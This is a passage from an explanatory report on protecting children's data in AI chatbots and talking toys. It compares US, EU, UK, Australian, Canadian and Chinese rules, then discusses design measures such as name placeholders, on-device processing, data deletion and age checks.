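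California has gone furthest. Its general privacy law already narrows the gap in protection for teenagers, since a business may not sell the data of someone it knows to be under 16 unless the teenager, or a parent if the child is under 13, has opted in. A business that wilfully disregards a customer's age is treated as knowing it. But the law would not have settled the Character.AI dispute, because it doesn't treat a transfer of data in a bankruptcy as a sale.

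In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children and technology. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that one of them, SB 1119, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies could face legal liability for failing to act, and OpenAI supported the bill. In tests of ChatGPT, such alerts often failed to reach parents. Because the law makes them mandatory, it probably requires companies to scan minors' conversations.

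Another of the bills, SB 867, bans toys with companion chatbots until 2031. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) contains the full text. Nobody may make or sell a toy "that includes a companion chatbot", offer one to a shop or possess one in order to sell it. Families can keep the toys they already own, though a parent who sells one second-hand would seem to break the law.

The bill gives no start date for the ban. Under California's constitution, an ordinary law takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day waiting period. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September, so the waiting period ends on 9 December and the ban starts on 1 January 2027. It ends exactly four years later, which matches the "4-year moratorium" described in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Padilla, who wrote the bill, argued that the toys lacked proper safeguards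 and would discuss sexually explicit topics with children.

The ban defines a toy as a physical product that a company designs, markets or makes for play by children under 16, so it doesn't cover an app on a tablet. Earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) set the age at 18, and the first referred to what the manufacturer "intended". Because the final definition includes marketing, it is harder for a company to avoid the ban with an age label.

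To count as a companion chatbot, a system must give adaptive, human-like responses and be capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain such a relationship and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response. A toy that retains nothing after the child switches it off would therefore have a better argument that it isn't a companion than a children's speaker with persistent memory. Lawmakers were mainly worried about what toys say, but the law could also push companies to give them less memory, which would be good for privacy.

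The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed the ban in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), arguing that it treats a toy with filters and parental controls like one with no safeguards, and so gives manufacturers no reason to compete on safety. This is a good objection to banning the whole category, although a company could still develop a safer toy to sell in other states or after 2031. SB 867 also doesn't require anyone to delete the conversations that toys have already stored, so the families of those children still depend on COPPA and on the company's policy.

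States can also bring cases. Florida accused the streaming company Roku of illegally collecting and selling children's data. Law360's *Fla., Roku Resolve Children's Data Privacy Suit* reports that Roku agreed to spend an estimated $25 million on parental controls and privacy protections for children.

### Bills in Congress

The House and Senate have passed different bills to extend children's privacy protections. The Senate unanimously approved COPPA 2.0 on 5 March 2026. It would extend protections like COPPA's to everyone under 17, with teenagers consenting for themselves. Loeb & Loeb reported in June that the bill had stalled in the House.

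The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, on 29 June. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) gives the vote as 267 to 117, only 11 more than the two-thirds its fast-track procedure required. The bill includes data-privacy protections for minors and parental controls for chatbots, and it lets states keep stricter laws. A late change removed a requirement for verifiable parental consent for its safeguards and parental tools.

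The two houses also disagree about when a company should count as knowing that a user is a child. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) compared the Senate's COPPA 2.0 with a separate House privacy bill, before it was clear which approach the KIDS Act would take. COPPA 2.0 would extend the standard to include knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The House bill would still require actual knowledge for smaller companies, but would hold larger ones responsible if they wilfully disregarded information that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the user is a child or teenager.

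If a girl tells a chatbot she is in fourth grade, her message would be good evidence against the company under the Senate's wording, since most fourth-graders are nine or ten. Under the House's wording, a lawyer would have to show that a large company had chosen to ignore such messages, and a small start-up could still argue that it didn't know her age. The Senate standard suits chatbots better because their users often reveal their age in passing.

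It also has a drawback. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made a similar argument about the KIDS Act, warning that companies afraid of liability would demand identity documents or face scans from everyone. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*, his colleague McKinney (2026) objects to the whole package as an attempt to control Americans' browsing and private messages. A chatbot company could take the less intrusive approach of acting on what a child has already told it, but a company worried about liability might still prefer to require documents.

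In August a Senate committee advanced its own Kids Online Safety Act (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*), leaving the House and Senate with rival versions. Several bills specifically about children and chatbots, including a Youth AI Privacy Act, had made no significant progress by June.

### Should the law rely on parents?

COPPA's basic assumption is that a parent can decide for a young child. A five-year-old can't judge what a company will do with her voice, and it's hard to think of anyone better to decide for her than a parent who has been informed. Consent also has to come before collection, whereas a complaint or a lawsuit comes after the harm. Parental consent also lets families make different choices. One parent may think a toy that remembers a shy child's worries is worth the risk, while another may not want a microphone in the bedroom.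 Ambrose, whose think tank receives funding from technology companies, argues for giving parents better controls rather than imposing bans and age checks, partly because bans also take useful tools away from children.

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California laws, he said that "Parents can't compete". He was talking mainly about addictive design, but the point also applies to data. To give informed consent to an AI toy, a parent has to understand its privacy policy, its suppliers' policies and how a memory summary differs from a transcript, all before knowing what the child will confide.

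Many parents don't know that their teenager uses AI, so they can't take part in decisions about it. Extending parental consent to older children would also let a controlling or violent parent veto where a teenager can seek help. COPPA 2.0 avoids this by requiring consent from teenagers themselves, but a fifteen-year-old who wants to use a chatbot is unlikely to read its data retention policy carefully.

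Obtaining consent also reduces privacy, because a parent may have to provide a card number or a photograph of an identity document to prove that they are a parent. And since obtaining consent is expensive, a company that runs a general chatbot has a strong incentive to declare that it doesn't allow children under 13 and do nothing more. Children who use the chatbot anyway have less protection than they would on a service that admitted them.

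The separate consent for sharing data with third parties is an improvement because it gives parents a choice they can understand and lets them refuse without losing the toy. But the amended rule's retention limits and security requirements seem likely to protect more children, since they work even when a parent agrees without reading the terms, and parental consent did nothing to secure Bondu's exposed console.

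## Data-protection standards in Europe, the United Kingdom and other countries

The main data-protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the EU in 2018. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. In both places, a parent's permission is only one of several grounds on which a company may use a child's data, and a company that has permission must still follow the rest of the law. The GDPR protects people of every age, so children don't lose its protection at 13, as they do under COPPA. American and Chinese companies must also follow it if they sell toys to families in the EU or the UK.

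### How the GDPR applies to a talking toy

The GDPR defines personal data as any information about a person whom someone could identify, directly or indirectly. If a toy's maker stores "Maya" with the toy's serial number, the name is personal data whether Maya said it or her father typed it in. If Maya tells the toy that Leo cried at the gate, her remark is personal data about Leo as well.

The maker needs a lawful basis for each use of the data. Article 6 lists six, and three could plausibly apply to a toy. The maker could ask for consent. It could argue that it needs the data to perform a contract, but the contract must be with the person the data is about, and a young child generally can't make a binding one. Or it could rely on its own "legitimate interests", such as making the toy work, if the child's interests don't outweigh them.

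Article 8 of the GDPR requires parental consent only when a company relies on consent to process personal data, offers an online service directly to a child, and the child is too young to consent alone. Children can consent for themselves at 16 unless a country sets a lower age, which can't be below 13. Germany kept 16, while France chose 15, Italy 14 and Belgium 13. For children below the national age, the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has agreed.

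Whatever its lawful basis, the maker must limit itself to the data it needs, a rule known as data minimisation. A toy needs Maya's approximate age to choose a suitable story, but it probably doesn't need her exact date of birth. Article 25 requires the maker to build such limits into the product and apply them by default, so they should protect a family that never opens the settings.

The maker must also explain what it does with personal data in clear and plain language, particularly when it addresses a child. A six-year-old is unlikely to read a privacy policy, so a toy might need to give a short spoken explanation, with a fuller notice for the parents.

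Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in several situations, including when a company collected it through an online service offered to a child. The GDPR's preamble adds that people can still use this right as adults, so Maya could ask at 20 for the deletion of what she said at seven. The company normally has a month to respond and must generally pass the request on to anyone it shared the data with. Exceptions include data needed for legal claims.

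The law on erasing personal data from a trained model is less settled. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It also said that a regulator could, in some cases, order a company to erase a model it had developed unlawfully. This power doesn't give parents a simple way to remove one child's conversations from a model.

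The GDPR sets stricter rules for some kinds of information, including health, religion and ethnic origin. A company may process such information only under one of a short list of conditions, and for a toy the most realistic is explicit consent, from a parent if the child is young. Bondu's toy may pick up all three kinds, so its makers would have to follow this rule in Europe. A child may mention her asthma without warning, so the makers would have to ask the parents for consent in advance, or detect such remarks and discard them, though software will miss some. The rule may apply even if the child never says the word "asthma", because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information revealing a sensitive fact indirectly can also count.

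### The UK Children's Code

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes a more detailed set of standards for children in *Age appropriate design* (2022), usually called the Children's Code. The Code has 15 standards and covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if the company didn't design them for children. A company with a popular chatbot would find it difficult to avoid the Code by setting a minimum age in its terms.

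Companies have had to conform to the Code since September 2021. It is not itself a law, but the ICO and the courts must take it into account. A company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it has complied with the GDPR.

The first standard makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, an idea from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. This affects whom a company may share data with. The ICO accepts protecting a child from abuse as a compelling reason to share data, but says that selling children's data for commercial reuse is unlikely to qualify.

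Many children never change their settings, so privacy must be high by default. The ICO's *Default settings* allows a company to use data without offering a choice only where its basic service depends on that data. Optional uses, including personalization, stay off until the child turns them on. Companies must also offer separate choices for separate features, so a toy's maker couldn't require a child to let the toy remember everything in order to hear stories.

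A company might argue that remembering is the basic service because it sells a companion rather than a storyteller. The ICO warns that it will look very carefully at such claims. The argument seems weak for most products, since a toy that forgets can still talk and tell stories. It would be stronger for a product sold mainly as a diary.

**Profiling** means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their interests, health or behaviour. The ICO's *Profiling* requires profiling to be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason, and rejects "providing a personalised service" as too vague a purpose. The ICO regards some profiling as fairly harmless, such as adding an animal theme to a closed online environment. Telling more fox stories to a girl who likes foxes would probably be similar. A memory summary that describes her as anxious about school is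 harder to defend. Companies may profile without offering a choice in some cases, such as when child-protection law requires it.

The ICO's *Connected toys and devices* uses an example almost identical to the product discussed here, a talking teddy bear that sends a child's speech to the company's servers and personalizes its replies. The company remains responsible even if it buys the online part from someone else. It should clearly indicate on the packaging that the toy is connected and let people read the privacy information before they buy.

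The toy should also show when it is recording, for example with a light. It may listen for a wake word, but it should show that it is listening and collect no personal data until it hears the word. Miko could adapt its robot fairly easily, since it already has a wake phrase. The light on Bondu's always-listening toy would stay on all the time, so a child would learn very little from it.

The ICO also anticipates that several children will share a toy. The default mode, which a visiting friend would use, should be suitable for any child, and regular users should have separate profiles. This is more practical than getting consent from the friend's parents, as COPPA would require. The Code doesn't apply to an electronic toy that never connects to the internet and stores its data only on the device, because the company has no access to that data.

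If a parent can monitor what a child does, the child must have an obvious sign of it. The ICO's *Parental controls* adapts the explanation to the child's age. Children aged six to nine should get an audio or video message saying that a parent is being told what they do online to help keep them safe. Children aged 10 and over should get material they can use by themselves, and from 13 that material should explain the balance between their privacy and their parents' role. Parents should also get information about the child's right to privacy. A toy with a dashboard that shows parents every transcript could meet this standard, but only if the toy tells the child that they can see the transcripts.

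### What has changed in Britain since 2025

Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a duty about children to the UK version of Article 25. According to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a government guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, the duty has applied since 5 February 2026 and requires online services that children are likely to use to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they design their safeguards. *ICO updates guidance on using children's information*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists these matters as how best to protect and support children, the fact that children may understand less about the risks and their rights, and their different needs at different ages.

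These ideas were already in the Code, but they are now in the legislation itself, so the ICO can act on a failure to consider them without relying on the Code. The duty is still fairly soft, because a company must take the matters into account but has some room to decide what to do about them.

Other parts of the Act loosened the rules. One made safeguarding children a "recognised" legitimate interest, so a company relying on it no longer has to weigh its interest against the child's. This could make it easier to scan conversations for signs of abuse, although the scanning must still be necessary. The Act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions, but the ICO's profiling standard still quotes the old rules. The ICO says in *The Children's code and children's online privacy* that its guidance is under review because of the Act. The government has also committed to new codes on education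 technology and on AI, according to the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation in *New UK data law* (2025).

### A six-year-old's name and transcripts

Suppose a company sells a talking bear in Germany and Britain. Theo, a six-year-old, tells the bear his name and mentions his asthma, and the company stores the transcript. No regulator in either country appears to have ruled on a toy like this, so the table is an interpretation of the rules.

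| What the company wants to do | Under the GDPR | What the UK Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Turn Theo's speech into text and answer him | Legitimate interests may be enough, without consent | A sign that the bear is recording |
| Call him "Theo" | Probably allowed, but a nickname would also work | Off until someone chooses it |
| Keep transcripts so the bear remembers him | Needs its own purpose, lawful basis and time limit | A separate choice, off by default |
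| Let his father read the transcripts | Needs the same, and a reason to keep every word | A message and a sign for Theo |
| Store the remark about asthma | Explicit consent from a parent, or deletion | The company must record and justify its reason |
| Train a model for other products | A separate purpose, for which consent is the safest basis | A separate choice, and a check against Theo's best interests |
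| Sell the transcripts to an advertiser | Very hard to justify | Unlikely to count as a compelling reason |

Before selling the bear, the company should also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and how the company will reduce them. This is one of the Code's 15 standards.

The Code expects children to turn on optional features themselves, which works badly for a six-year-old. Theo can't judge what a memory feature does, and the bear has no screen to explain it on. In practice his parents would decide, and if the company relied on consent, the law would require theirs. The company would still have to tell Theo something about the feature that he could understand.

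### How the answer differs from relying on parents

The European approach may require less of the company at the start. The company could answer Theo's questions on the basis of legitimate interests without contacting his parents, whereas COPPA would normally require their consent once the company kept a transcript.

Consent can't justify collecting or keeping more data than a company needs. Even if Theo's father agreed to let the company keep every word for ten years, the company would still have to show that it needed to. COPPA has similar limits, particularly since the 2025 amendments, but the GDPR applies them to more purposes and to teenagers.

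The rights also belong to Theo, although a parent will normally use them for him while he is small. Scottish law presumes that a child of 12 is mature enough to use them, and the ICO suggests this age as a reference point for the rest of the UK. A 12-year-old could therefore ask a company to delete her conversations without going through a parent, which she couldn't do under COPPA.

The European standards are vague. The company makes the first judgement about whether its interests outweigh a child's, and it may be years before anyone checks that judgement. A parent's refusal is at least clear and takes effect immediately. For a small child, the best arrangement would probably combine limits that apply to every family with a parent's power to refuse.

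### EU rules on toys and AI

EU product law also protects data, mainly through security requirements. Since August 2025, the EU's rules on radio equipment have required internet-connected toys to include safeguards for personal data and privacy. National authorities can remove toys that don't comply from the market, which may worry a small manufacturer more than a fine it can't pay. But Bondu's flaw was in a web console, so a test of the toy alone could easily have missed it.

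From August 2030, a toy-safety regulation that the EU adopted in 2025 will require manufacturers to consider the risks connected toys pose to children's mental health, but it leaves data protection largely to the GDPR. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to manipulate them in seriously harmful ways. It also sets standards for training data in high-risk systems, which could include some toys, but those standards don't apply yet. Neither law gives parents much new control over transcripts of their children's conversations.

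### Australia, Canada and China

Australia is about to adopt a binding code that resembles Britain's but relies more on consent. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) must register the final version by 10 December 2026, according to its *Children’s Online Privacy Code* page. The code will cover internet-connected consumer devices as well as apps and websites that children are likely to use. According to the OAIC's *Draft Explanatory Statement*, a breach of the registered code will count as an interference with privacy, which the OAIC can investigate.

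The draft *Privacy (Children’s Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026) could still change before registration. By default, it would let companies collect only information that is strictly necessary for the service, and only if collecting it is consistent with the child's best interests. Children could consent for themselves from age 15. For younger children, a parent would have to consent, and the company would also have to give the child a notice explaining what it was collecting, why, and how to withdraw consent. For sensitive information, such as health information, the company would often need the child's agreement as well.

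Consent would last no more than 12 months, whereas COPPA sets no fixed expiry date. If a girl used a toy from her sixth birthday to her ninth, her parents would have to agree at least three times, and each request would remind them that the toy was still collecting data. Busy parents might approve frequent requests without reading them, but consent for a forgotten toy would eventually expire.

The Australian draft would also let children under 15 consent on their own when they seek legal or health-related help in connection with a parent. For example, a girl whose stepfather hits her could agree to a support service's use of her data without asking her family. He might still be able to read her chats, because the draft requires a company to tell the child about monitoring but doesn't prohibit it.

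Children of any age could ask a company to destroy information about them, normally within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal duties. The company's privacy policy for children would have to explain when they could use a pseudonym and what they would lose by using one. Maya's family might learn from it that the toy worked just as well with a pseudonym such as "Captain".

Australia's parliament has passed a "digital duty of care" law. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that it will cover AI chatbots. It is a safety law, but companies may monitor more conversations to comply with it.

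The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Children's privacy code* (2026), issued on 20 October, is guidance on how the country's existing privacy law applies to children, not new legislation. Under the code, companies should provide high-privacy defaults, separate consent for each optional feature and practical ways to delete information. They should not use children's information to build profiles of them at all, which is stricter than Britain's position. This could cause problems for persistent memory, because a summary of a child's fears and friendships looks a lot like a profile.

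China regulates the relationship between the user and the machine more directly. On 10 April 2026, five government bodies published measures on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that companies may not offer virtual relatives or romantic partners to anyone under 18, and need explicit parental consent for children under 14. China's general privacy law also treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive.

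An earlier draft of the Chinese measures would have required companies to get users' agreement before using their conversations, according to *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. The ban on virtual relatives should reduce what children confide, since a girl would probably tell a great deal to a machine posing as her grandmother. But enforcing the ban requires age checks, which may mean collecting more data from everyone.

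| Place | Age at which a child can consent alone | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 13 to 16, depending on the country | Binding law |
| UK | 13 | Binding law, with a code that courts must consider |
| Australia (draft) | 15 | Binding once registered |
| Canada | Depends on the child's capacity | Guidance on existing law |
| China | 14 | Binding measures |

### Voluntary standards

In its guidance on AI and children, UNICEF, the UN children's agency, asks governments and companies to protect children's data and privacy. The IEEE, an engineering association, has a standard called 2089 that describes a process companies can follow to design age-appropriate digital services. The steps include identifying child users and assessing the risks to them. The standard is based on principles from the 5Rights Foundation.

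Both documents are voluntary. They can still matter if a school or retailer requires compliance before buying a product, or if consumer-protection authorities find that a company falsely advertises compliance. Under the UK Code, companies also should not use children's data in ways that go against industry codes of practice, so a voluntary standard might have some force there. The IEEE standard is probably more useful to a toy maker, because an auditor can more easily check whether the company followed a process than whether it respected a principle.

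### What regulators have enforced

The best-known European case about an AI companion is Italy's against Replika, a chatbot that its American maker, Luka, presents as a friend. In February 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no real age check. Luka said it excluded minors, but the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million after finding that it had not identified a proper lawful basis for its processing and that its privacy policy was inadequate. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

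The case shows that the GDPR can apply to a chatbot that officially has no child users. The order took effect immediately, but the fine came more than two years later.

In 2017, before the GDPR applied, Germany's Federal Network Agency banned My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected talking doll, as a hidden listening device and advised parents to destroy it. The agency acted under telecommunications law, which didn't require it to show that anyone had misused a recording.

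In Britain, the ICO's *Response to the government consultation* links to announcements of two fines in February 2026 for failures on children's privacy, one of £14.47 million for Reddit and another for MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above

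£17.5 million ÷ 0.04 = £437.5 million.

Most makers of AI toys are far smaller, so the fixed maximum applies to them. It could exceed their annual revenue, but the ICO takes a proportionate approach to fines and would be unlikely to impose the full amount.

The ICO's evidence suggests that protections often depend on children giving their real age. *What we've learned about profiling for age assurance* reports that platforms tend to rely on the age a user entered when their age-estimation software gives an unclear result. A child who claimed to be 18 may then lose the high-privacy defaults. In another document, the ICO records concerns that platforms infer a child's age, gender and ethnicity from information the child never knowingly gave, and that they use what children share for schoolwork to recommend content. All of this evidence concerns online platforms. The ICO doesn't seem to have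 published a comparable review of whether toy makers, who already know that their users are children, follow the Code.

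## Designs that let a system know less about a child

Most of these places legally require companies to collect no more data than they need, but let them decide how to do it. Companies have many options, from asking for a nickname at set-up to building a toy that never connects to the internet. Researchers have tested several on stored transcripts and recordings, but hardly any with children using a product.

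### Nicknames and placeholders

The simplest measure is not to collect the name. A set-up form could ask what the toy should call the child, and a parent could type "Captain". Later prompts and summaries would contain only the nickname, unless the child mentioned her real name. Some children might miss hearing their real names, but PIPER called every child by the name of a character on a tag and still received average ratings above 4 out of 5.

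A toy can also use the real name without sending it anywhere. It could store a clip of a voice saying "Hi, Maya" and play it before the reply arrives. To use the name mid-sentence, it needs a placeholder, a code that stands for the name outside the toy. *A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs* (2025) describes a process that finds the private details, generates replacements and swaps them in, then reverses the swap when the reply returns. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the list linking each code to the real words never leaves the user's device.

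Suppose the list in Maya's toy fox has a single entry, CHILD-1 for "Maya".

| What Maya says | What leaves the toy | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| "It's Maya! Tell me a joke about foxes." | "It's CHILD-1! Tell me a joke about foxes." | That she likes foxes |
| "I got a star at Hillside today." | The same words | Her school |
| "My brother Leo cried at the gate." | The same words | Her brother's name, and that he was upset |

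The model's first reply greets CHILD-1. The fox swaps "Maya" back in, so she hears her name although the model's provider never received it. Her other two remarks go out unchanged because neither Hillside nor Leo is on the list. The server normally resends earlier lines with each turn, so the third prompt contains both the school's name and her brother's. Anyone who knew the school could probably use them to identify Maya.

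A placeholder also hides the name only from companies further along the chain. If the toy sends its recordings to a server for transcription, that server receives the name in Maya's own voice before a placeholder can replace it. If another supplier turns the replies into speech, that supplier needs the real name to pronounce it. To keep the name from every company, the toy has to transcribe and produce speech itself.

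### Finding names that nobody listed

Maya's father could add Leo and Hillside to the list, but he can't predict every friend, teacher and swimming club she will mention, so the toy would have to recognize names that aren't on it. *Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested software for this on real maths-tutoring transcripts from two platforms for school pupils. The software ran entirely on one laptop. Two small models and a set of rules marked anything that might be personal, and a larger model decided what to remove.

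The best version found about 98% of the personal details. That sounds high, but a child who talks to a toy every evening mentions a lot of people. If the software has a 97.7% chance of catching each mention, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all of 30 mentions is

0.977^30 ≈ 0.50.

Misses can cluster. One of the smaller versions missed the name Isaac 10 times out of 56 in a single conversation. Nearly all the details in the transcripts were people's names, so the test gives little evidence of how often such software would miss the name of a school.

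Software can also remove too much. The widely used tool Presidio, with its default settings, was right about only 15% of what it flagged on one platform and 30% on the other. If a girl called Maya asked about the ancient Maya for her homework, the software might change her question to one about "the ancient CHILD-1" before sending it to the model. Zhang and colleagues' larger model is meant to prevent such mistakes, but it needed about 18 GB of memory and 11 seconds for each tutoring session. That is fine for cleaning up stored transcripts but far too much for a plush toy. The small models and rules found almost as many personal details without it, so a toy's maker could leave it out and accept more odd replies, although even one of the small models took nearly 5 GB.

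Weaker software on a device misses personal details in ways a parent would never notice. *P2Skill* (2026) describes a system that splits work between a small local model and a cloud model. In one example, neither of the local checks flagged a person's name, so the system sent the name to the cloud.

Errors can also occur when the system puts the real details back into the reply. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested his own software on invented contracts, letters and medical summaries. It restored at least 99% of placeholders in English, but only 94.6% of those for names in Russian, mainly because Russian surnames change with grammar and the software produced the wrong forms. If the cloud model alters a code, Gu and colleagues' system leaves the altered code in the reply, so a toy built this way might say it aloud. *Semantically-Aware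 LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (2025) uses realistic substitutes instead of codes. These read more naturally, but if the system failed to swap the real name back in, the fox would call Maya "Ella".

Even if software detects every name, the sentence can still contain other clues to the child's identity. Gu and colleagues' software can hide some of these, but the more it hides, the less information the model has to respond to. None of these tests involved a child talking to a toy. A placeholder seems well worth using for the name in the profile, which the toy already knows, but a company that uses one shouldn't describe the conversation as anonymous.

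### Keeping the conversation on the device

A toy that did all its processing on the device would not need placeholders. Speech recognition is nearly good enough for this with older children. In *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children*, Dutta, Chandupatla and Hansen (2025) adapted a small speech recognizer to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It made about 16 errors per 100 words on recordings of children aged 8 to 11 talking to a virtual science tutor.

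Transcribing a nine-second recording took about 3.5 seconds, a noticeable wait before a reply could begin. A model six times larger made 13 errors per 100 words, but took 17 seconds and heated the computer until it slowed down. *KIRA* (2026), a reading-screening system without such limits on size, made about 9 errors per 100 words on the same collection of recordings, using a model with 28 times as many parameters as the smallest one on the Pi.

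Younger children's speech is much harder for software to transcribe. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports an error rate of 18% for children aged 3 to 5 in a preschool, and between 21% and 111% for children at home, with the youngest at the high end. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts words the software added that weren't spoken. These errors affect placeholders too, since a name detector can't find "Hillside" in a transcript that reads "he'll slide".

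The language model is the harder part to fit into a toy. Xiao and colleagues ran the toys that 76 children designed in their study on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model they hosted themselves, so they didn't need a commercial provider to generate the replies. Their study shows that a small model can keep up a conversation with children aged 7 to 9, but the model ran on a server, not inside a toy.

A toy that works offline would cost more to build and would probably give worse answers. Its maker couldn't spot a child in danger and alert a parent. If the toy stored memories, someone who bought it second-hand might find them, so it would need encryption and a reset button that erased everything. For a family worried mainly about the company having their child's data, the offline toy still seems like the better choice.

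### Forgetting, deleting and not training

If a toy has to use the cloud, its maker can limit how long data stays there, which reduces how much a flaw like Bondu's could expose. If Maya makes 40 remarks an evening, a service that deletes them when she switches the toy off never holds more than 40. With a 90-day limit, it could hold up to 3,600, and if the company kept everything for two years, it would have about 29,200.

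In *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) recommend that a system's memory end with each session. They also recommend erasing temporary embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent what a text means, and not training on children's conversations unless a parent opts in. They illustrate the framework with a tutor for children under 13, but do not report testing it with children. The same limits have to apply to suppliers, because a model provider that keeps every prompt for 30 days will still have what the child said after a toy deletes its own copy at bedtime.

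Not training on children's speech has drawbacks, including for privacy. Dutta and colleagues cut their recognizer's error rate from 28.0% to 15.9% by training it on about 144 hours of children's speech. Speech recognition small enough to run inside a toy, which can keep audio off company servers, would be much worse at understanding children without such recordings. This is a good reason to build research collections to which families knowingly contribute, but it does little to justify taking recordings from bedrooms by default.

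### Asking less

The children in Zwart's study readily gave their names when a machine asked for them, so a toy that doesn't ask should collect less personal information. A designer can go further by giving the child something else to talk about. *Lilo* (2026), a chatbot that lets children practise difficult online conversations, gives them a scripted role so they don't have to talk about their own lives. Its designers describe this as partial protection, since what the children say still goes to a commercial cloud model.

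Children will mention personal details even when no one asks for them. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for researchers who interview pupils in class, advises against questions likely to draw out very personal information but warns that a child may still name a brother or sister in passing.

A toy could gently stop a child who started to give her address, perhaps by saying "You don't need to tell me where you live" and going back to the story. By then it has heard part of the address, so the interruption protects her only if the toy also discards what she said. It must not use the same line on a child who says that someone is hurting her, because she could easily conclude that she was wrong to tell. The toy would have to recognize a plea for help even when it contains identifying details, as it often does. Nobody seems to have tested such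 interruptions with children.

Designers can also make a system seem less like someone to confide in. Addae and colleagues argue that a chatbot that presents itself as friendly and empathetic may lead children to disclose more. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI now tells ChatGPT not to call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings when it talks to under-18s. But the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person.

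### Telling the child what the system knows

Zwart's experiment comes closest to testing a spoken notice with children. Most of the children didn't count the company as a recipient, even though Rob had named it. A company's name may mean very little to a nine-year-old. A notice like "The grown-ups who made me can read this" might work better, but that is a guess.

The rest of the evidence comes from adults. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American chatbot users for *From Awareness to Practice* and found that they seldom read privacy policies, so there is little reason to expect children to read them more often. Warnings at the right moment seem more promising. Nezhad and colleagues gave ten computer-science students a copy of ChatGPT with a panel that appeared when they tried to send a message containing a name, address or other personal detail. The panel offered to remove the detail,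 replace it with a fake or make it vaguer. Without the panel, the students mostly concentrated on the task and gave little thought to privacy, but they protected more of their personal details when they had it.

The researchers had planted the details themselves and built the panel to recognize all of them, so it never missed one. A six-year-old couldn't read such a panel, and most toys have no screen to show it on. Brookings' *Guarding your child's data footprint* suggests that parents and children aged 10 to 14 take turns naming details that are safe or unsafe to tell an AI. That seems a reasonable way to prepare a child for such warnings, though a tip sheet is advice, not evidence that the exercise works.

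For a younger child, the toy would have to speak its list of what it remembers. She could ask "What do you know about me?" and then tell it to forget something. The toy should read the answer from its stored memory, because a language model answering freely might leave things out or invent them. Speaking the list creates a problem in a shared bedroom, since Leo could pick up the fox and ask what it knows about Maya.

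The toy could also tell the child where it learned something, as in "Your dad told me you have a brother." The experiment with Jimmy suggests that children may be unsettled partly because the source is unexplained. But naming the source can embarrass a parent who typed "be gentle, her grandfather has just died" and didn't expect the toy to repeat it. The app would need to warn parents that the child may hear what they enter.

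### Finding out who is a child

A company that makes a toy for six-year-olds can treat everyone who talks to the toy as a child. A company that runs a general chatbot has to find out which users are children before it can treat them differently, and that requires collecting more data about everyone. This is the central problem with age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age.

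| Method | What the company or its supplier collects | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A stated age or date of birth | Any child can lie |
| Estimate from behaviour | When and how someone uses the account, over time | OpenAI's software took about 12% of minors for adults, according to a March 2026 report |
| Estimate from a face | A photo or short video | In 2026, the best software passed 1.7% of underage faces as 25 or over |
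| Document check | Usually a name, exact date of birth and photo | Shuts out people without documents, and a child may borrow a parent's |

The percentages answer different questions, so they don't rank the methods. Self-declaration collects the least and stops only honest children.

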